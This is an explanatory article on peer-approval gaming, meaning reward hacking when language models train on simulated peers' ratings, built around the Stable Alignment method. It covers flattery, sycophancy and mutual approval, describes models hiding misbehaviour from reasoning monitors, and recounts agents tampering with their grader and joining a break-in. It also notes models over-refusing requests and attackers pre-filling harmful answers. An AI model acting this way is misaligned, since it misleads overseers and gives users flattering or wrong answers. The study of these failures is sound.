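# Peer-approval gaming when language models are trained in simulated societies

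## How a language model is trained on the judgments of simulated peers

Peer-approval gaming is a suspected training failure in which a language model learns to win the approval of simulated peers rather than to answer well. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. To make it useful and well behaved, developers train it further with a signal that separates good answers from bad ones. This signal usually comes from people, but since about 2023 several research groups have taken it from simulated societies, in which language-model agents answer, judge and revise one another's text under fixed rules. A peer is an agent in such a society whose judgment of another agent's output feeds into training. Some of the researchers who built these societies claim that learning from peers protects a model against this kind of failure.

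### Fine-tuning, reward models and Goodhart's law

The simplest kind of further training is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests together with good answers to them, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) until it tends to produce similar answers. Good answers cost money. People also find it harder to write or judge useful examples as models approach human ability, according to *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to align models with less human labour.

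In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers as well as write them. Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, describe three steps. Developers first fine-tune the language model on demonstrations. They then train a second model, the reward model, on human comparisons so that it can score any answer with a single number. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers use a reward model because they can't pay people to rate every answer the algorithm tries. They usually assume that the chance a rater prefers the higher-scoring of two answers depends only on the difference between their scores, rising from fifty-fifty when the scores are equal to near certainty when they are far apart.

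A reward model is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of the thing they want. The danger is described by Goodhart's law, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) state in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. When they optimised against the proxies, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

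For the simplest method, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the gold score followed the formula R = d(α − βd). Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original behaviour, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Beyond d = α/β, if the formula still holds there, the score is lower than it was before optimisation.

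Some of this is due to chance. If the proxy equals true quality plus random noise, the highest-scoring answers will tend to be ones whose scores the noise has raised. But Gao and colleagues show that well-behaved noise can slow the rise in true quality but not reverse it, so the fall needs another explanation. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) offer one in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*: strong optimisation pushes a model towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and for these answers surface features such as length or an authoritative tone can decide the score.

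*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a ceiling on how much true reward can improve when a model is optimised against a proxy. The ceiling grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to build the proxy and K is the KL divergence the developers allow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by at most about 40 percent. Simulated peers can produce millions of comparisons, but the derivation assumes that each one reflects true quality apart from independent noise, and peers who share a misconception violate that assumption. The paper's experiment and the one by Gao and colleagues both used one reward model as the judge and a larger one as the truth, and neither took place in a simulated society.

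### The loop of peer training

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares answers in place of people. Peer training also puts the judge inside a conversation. An agent answers a question, one or more peers judge the answer, and in many designs the agent then revises it. The system turns the judgment into a training example or a reward, which an algorithm uses to update a model's weights. That model may be the agent itself or one that took no part in the conversation.

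A judgment can take several forms. Hillier and colleagues give the example of a pupil who adds 18 and 17 and gets 25. The teacher can mark the sum wrong, give the correct answer, 35, or point out that the pupil forgot to carry the ten. Simulated peers often give both a numerical score and an explanation.

A model is trained on its peers' judgments only if those judgments change its weights. In 2024 Hillier and colleagues observed that the collaborating language-model agents of the time mostly did not learn this way. Their weights stayed frozen, and only their memory or the text in front of them changed. An agent that gives in to its peers during a conversation may be unchanged afterwards, whereas peer-approval gaming concerns lasting changes to the model.

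Designs differ in when they use peer judgments to update the model's weights. Some researchers run the simulated society first and train the model later on the record. *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Stable Alignment, which saves answers, peer ratings and revisions as training data. *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-Based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, 2024) describes a variant in which one model plays every role in a social scene and then learns from the result. A model trained on a finished record cannot probe its judges for weak spots during training, but it can still learn whatever they happened to reward.

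Another design selects the best-rated agents. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms*, ran a small society through the simulated years 2000 to 2050, with one generation per decade. An evaluator gave each agent a fitness score based on its actions and its answers to a questionnaire about current social norms. High scorers survived and had offspring, which replaced the lowest scorers and inherited a mixture of their parents' personas, careers and worldviews, with some mutation. Each new set of norms drew on the conduct of the top-scoring agents and on a direction the researchers chose, so approval in one generation helped to define what would earn approval in the next. This method is related to peer training but is not an example of it, because the evaluator is not a peer and the underlying model's weights never change. To change the weights, a developer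 would have to fine-tune a model on what the survivors wrote.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) works out a theory of selection for a population of copies of one agent, which must choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. Selection favours whatever behaviour makes the population grow fastest in the long run. That depends on what the judges reward, which may not be quality. The judges in this model are human users, but the reasoning does not require them to be human.

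Live reinforcement learning has the shortest feedback loop, because peer scores become rewards while the conversation is still going on. *CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which agents propose, criticise and score solutions, and the scores are used to update the agents' weights. A model trained this way can drift towards whatever its current judges like, and because the judges are also being trained, their standards can drift with it.

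### One answer and three objections

An invented example helps distinguish several behaviours that people tend to lump together. A contestant on a game show picks one of three doors. Behind one is a car, and behind the others are goats. The host, who knows where the car is and must reveal a goat, opens one of the other doors and offers a switch. An agent answers that the contestant should accept, because switching wins two times in three. This is correct, though most people who first meet the puzzle refuse to believe it. Three peers object that two doors remain, so the chances must be equal. Each rates the answer 2 out of 7, and the agent may now revise it.

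Conformity means moving one's answer towards the group's because it is the group's answer, not because of the group's reasons. The conforming agent writes, "The chances are equal, so switching makes no difference," and would have written the same if its peers had announced their verdict without an argument.

Flattery is text that wins approval by pleasing the judge rather than by the merit of the answer. The flattering agent writes, "Thank you for three exceptionally perceptive comments. Switching wins two times in three." The answer is still right, so if the ratings rise to 5, the increase is due to the compliment.

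Approval-seeking is a learned disposition to do whatever the judge is expected to approve of, even where that departs from the task. How the agent revises its answer therefore depends on the judge. In front of these three peers, the approval-seeking agent probably writes that the chances are equal, exactly as the conforming agent did. In front of statisticians, it would keep its answer and add a formula. The two agents behave differently when a group rewards answers that differ from its own opinion. If the peers believe that the chances are equal but give high marks to anyone who stands firm, the conforming agent still adopts their view, while the approval-seeking agent keeps its original answer.

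Mutual approval is a pattern in which agents that judge one another all give high marks. It is a property of the group, so it cannot be identified from a single revision. For example, an agent leaves its answer unchanged, its peers give it a 7 in the next round, and it gives them 7s when it judges them. This can happen without any agreement between the agents, as long as generous marking is rewarded and spreads. Once right and wrong answers both get a 7, the rewards are all high and provide no information for the training algorithm to use.

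In research on models that people judge, the related term "sycophancy" means a model's tendency to side with a user's beliefs even when they are false. Wang and colleagues distinguish a surface kind, which uses phrases of agreement, from a deeper kind, in which the model builds arguments that suit the user and suppresses the evidence against them. In the game-show case, the deeper kind would be a fluent argument for equal chances that never mentions what the host knows. A penalty on compliments would catch the flattering agent but not an agent that argues this way.

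Conformity is hard to distinguish from a change of answer prompted by a sound objection. Suppose the question had not said that the host knows where the car is, and one peer points out that if the host opened a door at random and happened to reveal a goat, the chances are equal. A good agent would then write that switching wins two times in three if the host knew where the car was, but makes no difference if he chose at random. This revision moves the agent towards the group and will probably raise its rating. A researcher who only counts how often agents change their answers after criticism would treat it as conformity. To separate the two, the researcher has to vary the reasons peers give independently of how many peers disagree, for instance by having a lone peer raise the sound objection, or by having three peers disagree without giving a reason. An agent that weighs reasons should respond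 to the lone peer, and should need more than the three peers' disagreement to change its answer.

### Gaming as an outcome

Reward gaming means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. In peer-approval gaming, the score is the approval of simulated peers, so their ratings rise but quality does not. Wang and colleagues report a stricter definition, under which true performance has to fall. Peer-approval gaming is an outcome, whereas approval-seeking is a disposition the model has acquired, and either can occur without the other.

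Gaming can arise even when nothing in the system wishes to please. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) considers a model that produces the kind of answer that goes with praise. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times the chance that the judge praises it. The paper proves that this is also the best solution to an ordinary reward problem in which the reward is the logarithm of the chance of praise and there is a penalty for moving away from the original model. With made-up numbers for the game show, suppose the model gives the right answer 60 percent of the time, and the peers praise 10 percent of right answers and 90 percent of wrong ones. After training on praise, the share of right answers falls to about 14 percent, while the share of answers that win praise rises from 42 percent to about 79 percent.

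This is peer-approval gaming by any definition, but the numbers don't show what the model has learned. It may have learned to predict which answers its judges will approve, or it may have learned a false belief about the Monty Hall problem, which it would repeat to any audience, including statisticians. A model can also seek approval without gaming. If it seeks only approval and its peers approve only of excellent answers, it will give excellent answers, and nobody will notice a problem until the judges change. Showing that a model is gaming therefore requires a measure of quality that does not come from the peers. To show that it seeks approval, researchers have to change the judges while keeping the question the same.

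### Three views

Researchers disagree about how to classify peer training. Cao and colleagues classify simulated social interaction as feedback from the environment, along with software tools and robotics, and put reward models in a separate class. Wang and colleagues argue that human feedback, AI feedback and automatic checking all consist of an imperfect evaluator assigning a number to an output. That description seems to fit a panel of peers as well.

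One view is that peer feedback avoids gaming, because the model learns from explanations and revised answers and has no separate reward model to exploit. A second view is that the peers are in effect a reward model, because training still optimizes for the approval of a fallible judge. A third view is that whether gaming occurs depends on the rules for peer feedback, such as who judges whom, what earns a reward and whether anyone outside the group checks the answers.

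## The case that simulated peers avoid the gaming of reward models

Liu, Yang and colleagues write that Stable Alignment "effectively addresses instability and reward gaming concerns" that come with reinforcement learning on a reward model. The preprint of their paper, *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions* (2023), says that a model may game the reward model by producing long, nonsensical text that scores well while dodging controversial questions.

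Liu and colleagues based their alternative on how people learn by saying something, seeing how others react and adjusting. Ordinary training gives a language model no such experience, and they think this is why models so often recite stock refusals. They built a simulated society to supply the reactions.

### A hundred agents on a grid

The society, called Sandbox, is a 10-by-10 grid with one agent in each cell. Liu and colleagues ran three such societies, each on a different OpenAI model: text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. They gave the agents 9,662 controversial or risky questions from a dataset published by Anthropic. One example is how to steal money from a cash register without getting caught.

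All hundred agents in a society run on the same model, so they differ mainly in their memories. Each agent's memory holds the questions it has encountered, its answers, and the feedback and ratings those answers received. When a new question comes in, the system looks for the most similar old one and, if the match is close enough, adds the agent's old answer to its prompt. This makes the agent's opinions more consistent over time. Because the model's weights are frozen, memory is also the only place an agent can keep what it has learned from its peers.

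Liu and colleagues call the cycle of discussion Back-Scatter. Suppose an agent receives the cash-register question and drafts a reply suggesting that the thief wait for the shift change. The system sends the question and the draft to a few peers in nearby or more distant cells. Each peer gives the draft two ratings from 1 to 7, one for how well it fits shared social values and one for how much the peer would like to keep talking to whoever wrote it, and explains both. One peer might give a 2 for values because the reply would help someone commit theft. The agent then reads the feedback and rewrites its draft, in the paper's words, "in anticipation of more favorable feedback in future interactions." It stores the new version in memory, where it will influence later answers to similar questions.

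The observers don't take part in this discussion. They are instances of ChatGPT without a memory, and they rate each answer for alignment and engagement before and after the revision. Liu and colleagues intended them as objective judges and included their ratings in the training data.

The simulation ends when the product of the average alignment and engagement ratings stops rising. Blanket refusal scores badly on this measure. A society that politely declined every question might average 6 for alignment and 2 for engagement, for a product of 12. A society that discussed the questions and averaged 5 on both would score 25.

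### From conversations to training data

Liu and colleagues turned the record of these conversations into about 169,000 training examples, which they used to train Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B that already followed instructions. LLaMA 7B is a language model with 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. LLaMA took no part in the simulation, so other models produced every answer and rating in the record.

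Imitation data show the model which answers to give. Each batch contains four answers to the same question, one rated highest and three rated lower. Training makes the highest-rated answer more likely and the others less likely, penalizing an answer more the further its rating falls below the best.

Self-critic data train the model to judge answers. The model gets a question and a good or bad answer, and has to write the kind of feedback the peers gave.

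Realignment data put the bad answer into the request. For the cash register, the request might read, "How do I steal from the register? I'm going to wait for the shift change. What next?" The model has to write the criticism and then a better answer, which is why this stage comes after the self-critic stage. People who try to break a chatbot's safeguards also supply the beginning of a harmful answer, hoping the chatbot will continue it.

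### Results on LLaMA 7B

Liu and colleagues compared Stable Alignment with other ways of learning from the same record. Plain fine-tuning copies only the good answers. TRLX, an open-source implementation of reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains against a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, and RRHF learns from rankings.

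The main test, HH, has 200 questions about being helpful, honest and harmless. Its adversarial version adds a bad answer to the end of each request. People rated the replies to both from 1 (extremely misaligned) to 10 (extremely aligned). TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, needs no raters because the model has to pick the true answer from a list.

| Method | HH | HH, adversarial | TruthfulQA |
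|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, no further training | 4.34 | 3.28 | 0.28 |
| Alpaca, no peer data | 5.49 | 2.52 | 0.30 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 6.31 | 3.49 | 0.34 |
| TRLX (reward model) | 5.69 | 5.22 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 | 0.36 |
| RRHF | 6.40 | 6.24 | 0.38 |
| Stable Alignment, imitation only | 6.43 | 6.27 | 0.40 |
| Stable Alignment, imitation and self-critic | 6.56 | 6.59 | 0.47 |
| Stable Alignment, all three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 | 0.53 |
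| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 | 0.60 |

Stable Alignment also scored higher than the other LLaMA-based methods on three tests of moral judgment, though RRHF came close on two. In side-by-side comparisons, crowd workers preferred its replies more than half the time against every other model except ChatGPT. Another 206 participants in the United States rated replies on a 7-point scale. They found Stable Alignment about as harmless as ChatGPT (5.52 against 5.69) and more engaging (4.68 against 4.15).

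None of these scores came from the simulated peers, so they provide an independent test for gaming. If LLaMA had only learned to please a society of GPT models, people would have had little reason to prefer its answers. The human ratings are an imperfect check, because the raters used much the same criteria as the peers and may share some of their weaknesses, such as a liking for a considerate tone. TruthfulQA is stronger evidence, because a considerate tone does not raise the score and the simulation did not cover its topics. The score still rose from 0.34 with plain fine-tuning to 0.53 with Stable Alignment. LLaMA also kept its general knowledge, scoring 33.7 as Alpaca and 34.2 after Stable Alignment on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

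It is less clear that the reward-model baseline did badly because of gaming. Gaming should have given TRLX high scores from its reward model and low ones from people. But when Liu and colleagues scored both methods with the reward model that TRLX used, Stable Alignment gained more reward in fewer training steps, although it had never trained on that reward. TRLX seems to have been slow to raise even its own score, which looks more like a training problem than gaming. Liu and colleagues suggest that methods with a reward model may have done worse either because the reward model was flawed or because stable training with one is difficult.

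Doing without a reward model also accounts for only part of Stable Alignment's lead over TRLX. DPO trains no separate reward model either, and it beat TRLX by 0.85 points on HH and 0.61 on the adversarial version, compared with 1.66 and 3.01 for Stable Alignment. With imitation data alone, Stable Alignment did about as well as DPO and RRHF. Most of the further gain in human ratings came with the realignment data, which raised the adversarial score from 6.59 to 8.23. Some of this gain probably comes from practice with the format, because the realignment examples and the adversarial test both present a request with a bad answer attached. Such practice doesn't explain the steady rise on TruthfulQA, but each stage also added training examples, so the benefit may come partly from more data.

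The method helped stronger models less. Google's PaLM 2 Bison rose from 6.21 to 7.49 on HH, while the larger PaLM 2 Unicorn rose only from 7.33 to 7.55, perhaps because it had little left to learn from the simulated society. Current models are far stronger than any of these, so the gains on LLaMA 7B are a poor predictor of how much the method would improve them.

Liu and colleagues also mention that their models sometimes give generic answers and tend to reject requests that look dangerous before working out what the user wants, a weakness that would fit a model trained on approval. One refusal to help with a bank robbery includes the sentence "Let's work together to create a safer and more just society for all." Liu and colleagues find more empathy in their model's replies than in ChatGPT's, which they attribute to training on social interactions instead of a proxy. But a model that had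 only learned which phrases a polite panel likes might well write the quoted sentence too.

### Why a record of peer judgments might be hard to game

The argument is mainly that Stable Alignment uses no reward model during training. A model trained against a reward model tries many thousands of answers, so it can find an odd phrasing that raises the score, and training will then produce more of it. In Stable Alignment, the judging ends before training starts, so nobody scores an odd phrasing that LLaMA comes up with during training, and the phrasing brings no advantage.

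A fixed record also offers some protection if unfamiliar answers caused the drop in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. It contains only answers that language models wrote in the normal course of discussion, and judges are probably most reliable on those.

Agents do some search inside the simulation when they rewrite their answers to earn better ratings. Because their weights never change, they can only read their feedback and try again. This is a poor way to find a bizarre exploit, but it may be enough to discover that a warmer tone raises the engagement rating. LLaMA would then learn that tone from the record of the simulation.

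An experiment like Gao and colleagues' would test the claim by training a model harder and harder on peer judgments and checking whether human ratings start to fall while peer ratings keep rising. Liu and colleagues did roughly half of this. They found that penalizing low-rated answers too strongly lowered the model's alignment ratings and made its text less fluent. But they didn't report peer ratings for the same answers, so the decline could be gaming or just damage to the model.

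The peers' reasons and revisions are also meant to reduce gaming. An agent given only a score of 2 out of 7 can't tell what is wrong with its draft, and almost any change that raises the score will do. If peers also explain the fault and show how to fix it, there is less room for irrelevant changes. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) provides some support for this. It studies language models that write strategies for games in which selfish play hurts the group. In two games and with two models, feedback that included several measures of how the group fared worked at least as well as a single reward. The paper's explanation is that one number can hide different failures. For instance, a low total could mean that the players had fought over a resource or that they had used it up.

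But richer feedback did not stop deliberate cheating in that study. When the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the system, it found five exploits. Those that bypassed the rules of the game raised the reward by up to 59 times and also improved the social measures. The researchers saw no cheating without such prompting. The measures in these games came from the environment, not from simulated peers. Peers' written objections might be harder to satisfy with a trick, or easier if the trick is rhetorical.

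Liu and colleagues also rely on having many judges. If one peer overrates an answer by accident, others will probably rate it lower. Liu and colleagues describe the answer that ends up in an agent's memory as a group consensus. Training on the output of a single agent gave somewhat worse results. Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes, and in each of these societies all the peers run on the same model.

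Keeping LLaMA out of the simulation was intended to prevent model collapse, in which models can deteriorate from training on their own output. It may also be a further safeguard against gaming, because LLaMA and its judges never adapt to each other. The judges' standards therefore can't drift along with the model, as they might in a live system such as CoMAS. The agents also have little chance to develop mutual approval, since a peer doesn't know whose answer it is rating and gains nothing by being generous.

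Simulated peers may still pass on a reward model's preferences, because OpenAI used reward models to train some of the models that populated Sandbox. Liu and colleagues tested for this by running simulations with only agents that had not gone through such training, such as text-davinci-002. LLaMA did almost as well when trained on the resulting data, scoring 7.31 instead of 7.35 on HH, about 8.2 either way on the adversarial version, and 0.52 instead of 0.53 on TruthfulQA. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on peers shaped by a reward model. However, the paper mentions no change to the observers, and ChatGPT did go through reward-model training.

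### Feedback collapse

*Rethinking AI Alignment*, a 2026 position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, makes a broader case for peer feedback under the name Social Reinforcement Learning. It starts from two persistent faults of current systems: hallucination, in which a model produces fluent but false content, and what the paper calls moral drift, a movement towards exploitative or harmful behaviour. The paper argues that both plausibly have a single cause, "feedback collapse", in which developers compress complex human values into fixed scores and freeze them before training. The training signal then loses its connection with truth and rightness, and the model tends to fail in conditions unlike those in its training.

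*The Specification Trap* (2025) develops a similar complaint at more length. It argues that a reward model has to combine the preferences of people whose values conflict, which means putting them on one scale even where no common scale exists. Developers then freeze the reward model and optimise against it. Retraining only replaces one frozen model with another, and between retrainings nothing connects the system to the values behind it.

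*Alignment by Socialization* uses a theoretical model to show how fixed weights can lead an agent to break a rule of conduct. The more the weighted value of the agent's task exceeds that of the rule, the more likely the agent is to choose the task. In a simple version, the chance that it breaks the rule is 1/(1 + e^(c − v)), where v is the weighted value of the task and c that of the rule. If c is 5, the agent breaks the rule about 2 percent of the time for a task worth 1, half the time for a task worth 5, and more than 99 percent of the time for a task worth 10. A valuable enough task will outweigh the rule even in situations where people never reward breaking it.

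An agent that keeps count of what people reward in each situation converges on the trade-offs they actually make. This is a reason to keep feedback going, as advocates of Social Reinforcement Learning want. But ongoing feedback is only as good as its judges. Later training that rewards only the task can also undo what the agent has learned, although this takes longer the more experience the agent has.

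Feedback collapse is less convincing as the single cause of both faults. LLaMA scored only 0.28 on TruthfulQA before any training on feedback and 0.31 after reward-model training. TruthfulQA covers only some kinds of false statement, but for those, the reward model failed to correct misconceptions that LLaMA already had.

The diagnosis also conflicts with the case for Stable Alignment. Liu and colleagues protect their model by completing the judgments before training, which is the freezing that *Rethinking AI Alignment* blames. They acknowledge part of the problem, listing as a limitation that Sandbox treats social norms as static. A society that kept judging during training could keep up with changing norms, but it would also let the model probe the judges for weak spots again. Developers could compromise by periodically running a new simulation with different peers and training on each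 record in turn. The model would then have less time to exploit any one set of judges, though weaknesses shared by all the sets would remain.

### Critique, reputation, observation and sanction

*Rethinking AI Alignment* proposes to train agents in social environments driven by peer critique, reputation, observation and sanction, so that alignment becomes a continuing negotiation. The paper's abstract calls the approach a promising route to protecting the integrity of feedback and says it offers ways to correct factual errors and stabilise ethical norms, but reports no experiment. The available evidence on the four mechanisms comes from other work, mostly outside simulated societies.

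Critique has the most direct support, because adding self-critic data improved Stable Alignment's results on every test. *Alignment is social*, a talk at ICML, outlined a more ambitious use of critique, in which reinforcement learning would train models to justify their behaviour in a social debate. Bad behaviour is presumably harder to defend to an audience that can answer back. But the model could learn to produce justifications that persuade the audience, whether or not they are sound.

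Reputation could discourage gaming beyond a single answer, since an agent that fooled its peers would lose standing once they noticed. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) examines this mechanism in simple learning agents rather than language models. Reputation feedback let cooperation take hold under a wider range of conditions, mainly by changing how the agents used social information when they learned. The switch between cooperation and defection was abrupt, so a small change in conditions could presumably tip a whole population from one to the other.

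*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, Hailes and colleagues, 2021) reports less encouraging results with similar agents. Such agents have to agree on what a reputation means and what conduct earns a good one. Several stable outcomes are possible, and the agents often settled into bad ones. In a society of language models, one bad outcome would be a norm that gives the most agreeable agents the best reputations. Flattery would then earn rewards well beyond the conversation in which it occurred.

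Observation might mean that agents learn by watching one another, or that they behave better when others can see them. *Alignment by Socialization* recounts an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 that gives some reason to doubt both effects. About 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation turned a shared package registry into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much of the agents' activity was an attempt to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. Some agents refused or showed restraint. The agents weren't judging one another's work for training, so the incident didn't test Social Reinforcement Learning, but contact between agents didn't prevent a large group from targeting its grader.

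Peers can punish only the misbehaviour they detect. *Alignment by Socialization* also describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. When the optimisation was strong enough, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. Simulated peers who punish what they see in an answer could produce the same result.

Peers may also punish an agent that doesn't deserve it, such as one that answers the game-show puzzle correctly. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses almost the same name for an approach that assumes evaluators may be lazy, mistaken or hostile. Its agent receives a second, much sparser signal, which it uses only to check which evaluators to trust.

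## The case that peer ratings are a reward model under another name

A reward model scores an answer, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If simulated peers do the same job, they should have the same weaknesses. Ecosyste.ms' *Stable Alignment*, an entry in a directory of open-source software, includes the team's README, which says that a reward model "can be gamed during optimization", whereas Stable Alignment trains directly on recorded interactions. Hugging Face's *Model Card for So(cially)-Good LM*, the team's page for the released model, calls a reward model "likely to be gamed". But Stable Alignment also produces ratings, and these ratings also change a model's weights.

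### Two questions for the peers

Each peer in Sandbox answers two questions about a draft. One is how far the answer is "aligned with shared social values", on a scale from 1 to 7. The prompt describes a good answer as harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful, with no false information and a step-by-step explanation. A single rating covers all of these qualities, so a polite answer with a mistake and a rude answer without one might both get a 5.

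The other question is how much the peer would "love to continue talking to" the agent. It measures the agent more than the answer, and a correct but curt answer can score badly.

The agent then revises its draft to earn better feedback. Liu and colleagues write that this incentive should foster "improved alignment and impression management". Impression management is a term from sociology for people's efforts to control how others see them. Liu and colleagues use the term approvingly, since they believe that people learn social norms by trying to make a good impression. But if the judges can't tell a good answer from one that only makes a good impression, they will give both the same ratings, which is also a problem with reward models.

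### How judgments reach LLaMA

The peers' comments affect the wording of the answers, and the observers' ratings affect which answers LLaMA imitates. All the observers are copies of ChatGPT, so at least some of the numbers used to update LLaMA's weights come from a single frozen model that reads an answer and scores it. That model learned to judge in a different way from an ordinary reward model, but it has much the same role in training.

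Self-critic training also trains LLaMA directly on the peers' comments by teaching it to write them. According to the README, more than half of the full data set (94,600 of 169,000 examples) is self-critic data. A model that can predict what its judges will object to has the main skill that approval-seeking requires. But an honest editor needs the same skill, so the training data alone can't show whether LLaMA learned to seek approval or to edit honestly.

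The role of the engagement ratings is less clear. Training uses a single rating for each answer, and Liu and colleagues give no formula for combining the alignment and engagement ratings. They say the single rating measures how socially aligned the answer is, which suggests that it doesn't include engagement. A setting in the README's training command puts the rating on a scale from 1 to 7. That would fit the alignment rating alone or an average of the two, but not their product, which can reach 49.

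Whether the final rating uses alignment alone or averages it with engagement could affect what LLaMA learns. Suppose a blunt, correct answer gets 7 for alignment and 3 for engagement, while a charming but vaguer one gets 6 for both. The blunt answer rates higher on alignment, but the charming one has the higher average, 6 to 5, so averaging would teach LLaMA to imitate the charming one. Engagement ratings influence the data even if they are left out of the final rating, because agents revise their drafts to do well on both questions.

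### From a rating to the weights

The imitation and realignment stages use a loss, J, which training tries to reduce. J is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each word of an answer, usually averaged over the answer. A J of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent per word, and a J of 1.8 to about 17 percent. A lower J means the model is more likely to write that answer itself.

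Each batch contains several answers to one question, with ratings r. The total loss is

J = J_best + λ · Σ max(J_best − J_i + (r_best − r_i) · M, 0)

where J_best and r_best belong to the highest-rated answer, and the sum runs over the other answers. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty, and M converts a gap in ratings into a gap in J. Without the penalty, this would be ordinary fine-tuning on the best answer. The penalty applies until the model finds each lower-rated answer less likely than the best one by a margin that grows with the gap in ratings.

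In the game-show puzzle, for example, a pleasing answer agrees with the judges that the chances are equal and gets a 7, while a blunt answer says that switching wins two times in three and gets a 4. Suppose J is 2.0 for the pleasing answer and 1.8 for the blunt one, so the model is at first more likely to write the blunt one. Suppose also that M is 0.1, so the rating gap of 3 requires a margin of 0.3. The penalty is 2.0 − 1.8 + 0.3 = 0.5. With the λ of 0.2 that Liu and colleagues recommend, the total loss is 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.10. Training can reduce this loss by making the pleasing answer more likely and the blunt one less likely.

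If the judges swap their ratings, the blunt answer becomes the top-rated one, though the question, the answers and the model are unchanged. The penalty is now 1.8 − 2.0 + 0.3 = 0.1, the total loss is 1.82, and training pushes both answers in the opposite direction. Once the record exists, the rating is the formula's only measure of an answer's quality, so a judge who prefers the pleasing answer will teach LLaMA to prefer it.

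A small difference in ratings is enough for this. If the blunt answer had received a 6, training would at first push against it just as hard. That push would only end sooner, once the blunt answer's J exceeded the pleasing answer's by 0.1 instead of 0.3, and the model would still imitate the pleasing answer in full. If a compliment lifts one answer from 5 to 6 in a batch where everything else gets a 5, LLaMA learns the answer with the compliment.

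The paper's pseudo-code differs slightly from the formula because it averages the penalties before setting negative values to zero. Suppose the expression inside the brackets is 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5 for three lower-rated answers. The formula sets the negative value to zero and adds the others to get 1.0. The pseudo-code gets a negative average and sets that to zero, so one very unlikely answer cancels the penalty for two plausible ones.

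The README's command also sets the margin constant to 10, far above the 0.1 in the example. If the code multiplies this by the raw ratings, a rating gap of 3 requires a difference of 30 in J, which training is unlikely to reach. If it divides the ratings by 7 first, the required difference is still about 4.3, so the model would have to assign each word of the blunt answer a probability about 70 times lower, on average, than each word of the pleasing one. With either scaling, the penalty on low-rated answers would push in the same direction as in the example but last much longer.

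### What the paper's own checks can show

Liu and colleagues also ran simulations with only one agent, which had no peers to learn from. LLaMA scored 7.22 on HH after training on the resulting data, compared with 7.35 after training on data from the full society. The starting model, Alpaca, scored 5.49, so the single-agent data produced about 93 percent of the improvement. The paper lists a spread of about 1.5 points beside these scores. If this is the standard deviation over the 200 test questions, a gap of 0.13 could easily be chance. LLaMA 2, a later version of the model, rose from 5.73 as Alpaca to 7.26 with one agent and 7.42 with a society.

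Most of the benefit on this test came from something other than the exchange between peers. A capable model wrote the answers, and the observers presumably still rated them. We would expect this result if the method mainly transfers a strong model's answers and judgments to a weaker model.

The society mattered more on a test of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, where a higher score is better. LLaMA scored 10.6 as Alpaca, 11.5 with one agent and 13.7 with the full society, so the lone agent accounted for less than a third of the improvement. Liu and colleagues explain that an agent without peers cannot improve during the simulation, which limits what a model can learn from it. The peers therefore seem to have improved the training data. This is compatible with their ratings acting as a reward, because the same data set can contain both better examples and a fallible score.

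Simulations that used only agents without reward-model training also gave almost the same scores as the standard ones. This is less surprising given the README's statistics. A society of text-davinci-002 agents, which Liu and colleagues class as not based on a reward model, supplied 72,700 of the 169,000 standard examples and 18,200 of the 25,600 realignment examples. So the standard version of LLaMA had already learned a good deal from the kind of agent used in the check.

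The check also addresses the source of the judges' preferences, making it less likely that LLaMA inherited the quirks of OpenAI's reward models through the agents. But training can exploit a judge's mistakes wherever they come from. A panel trained without any reward model might still overrate a warm tone, and LLaMA would then learn to use one.

Stable Alignment also raised the score from TRLX's reward model faster than TRLX did, so that score and the judges' ratings must agree on a lot. Both may track real quality, which would fit the ratings that people gave, but they may also share some mistakes. This comparison is a weak test for gaming because it relies on the kind of score that the team describes as easy to game.

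The human ratings for engagement are more suggestive. Participants rated Stable Alignment and ChatGPT about equally on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and impartiality, but rated Stable Alignment about 0.3 standard deviations higher on engagement. Liu and colleagues report that this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Engagement is also one of the two things that peers rated in Sandbox.

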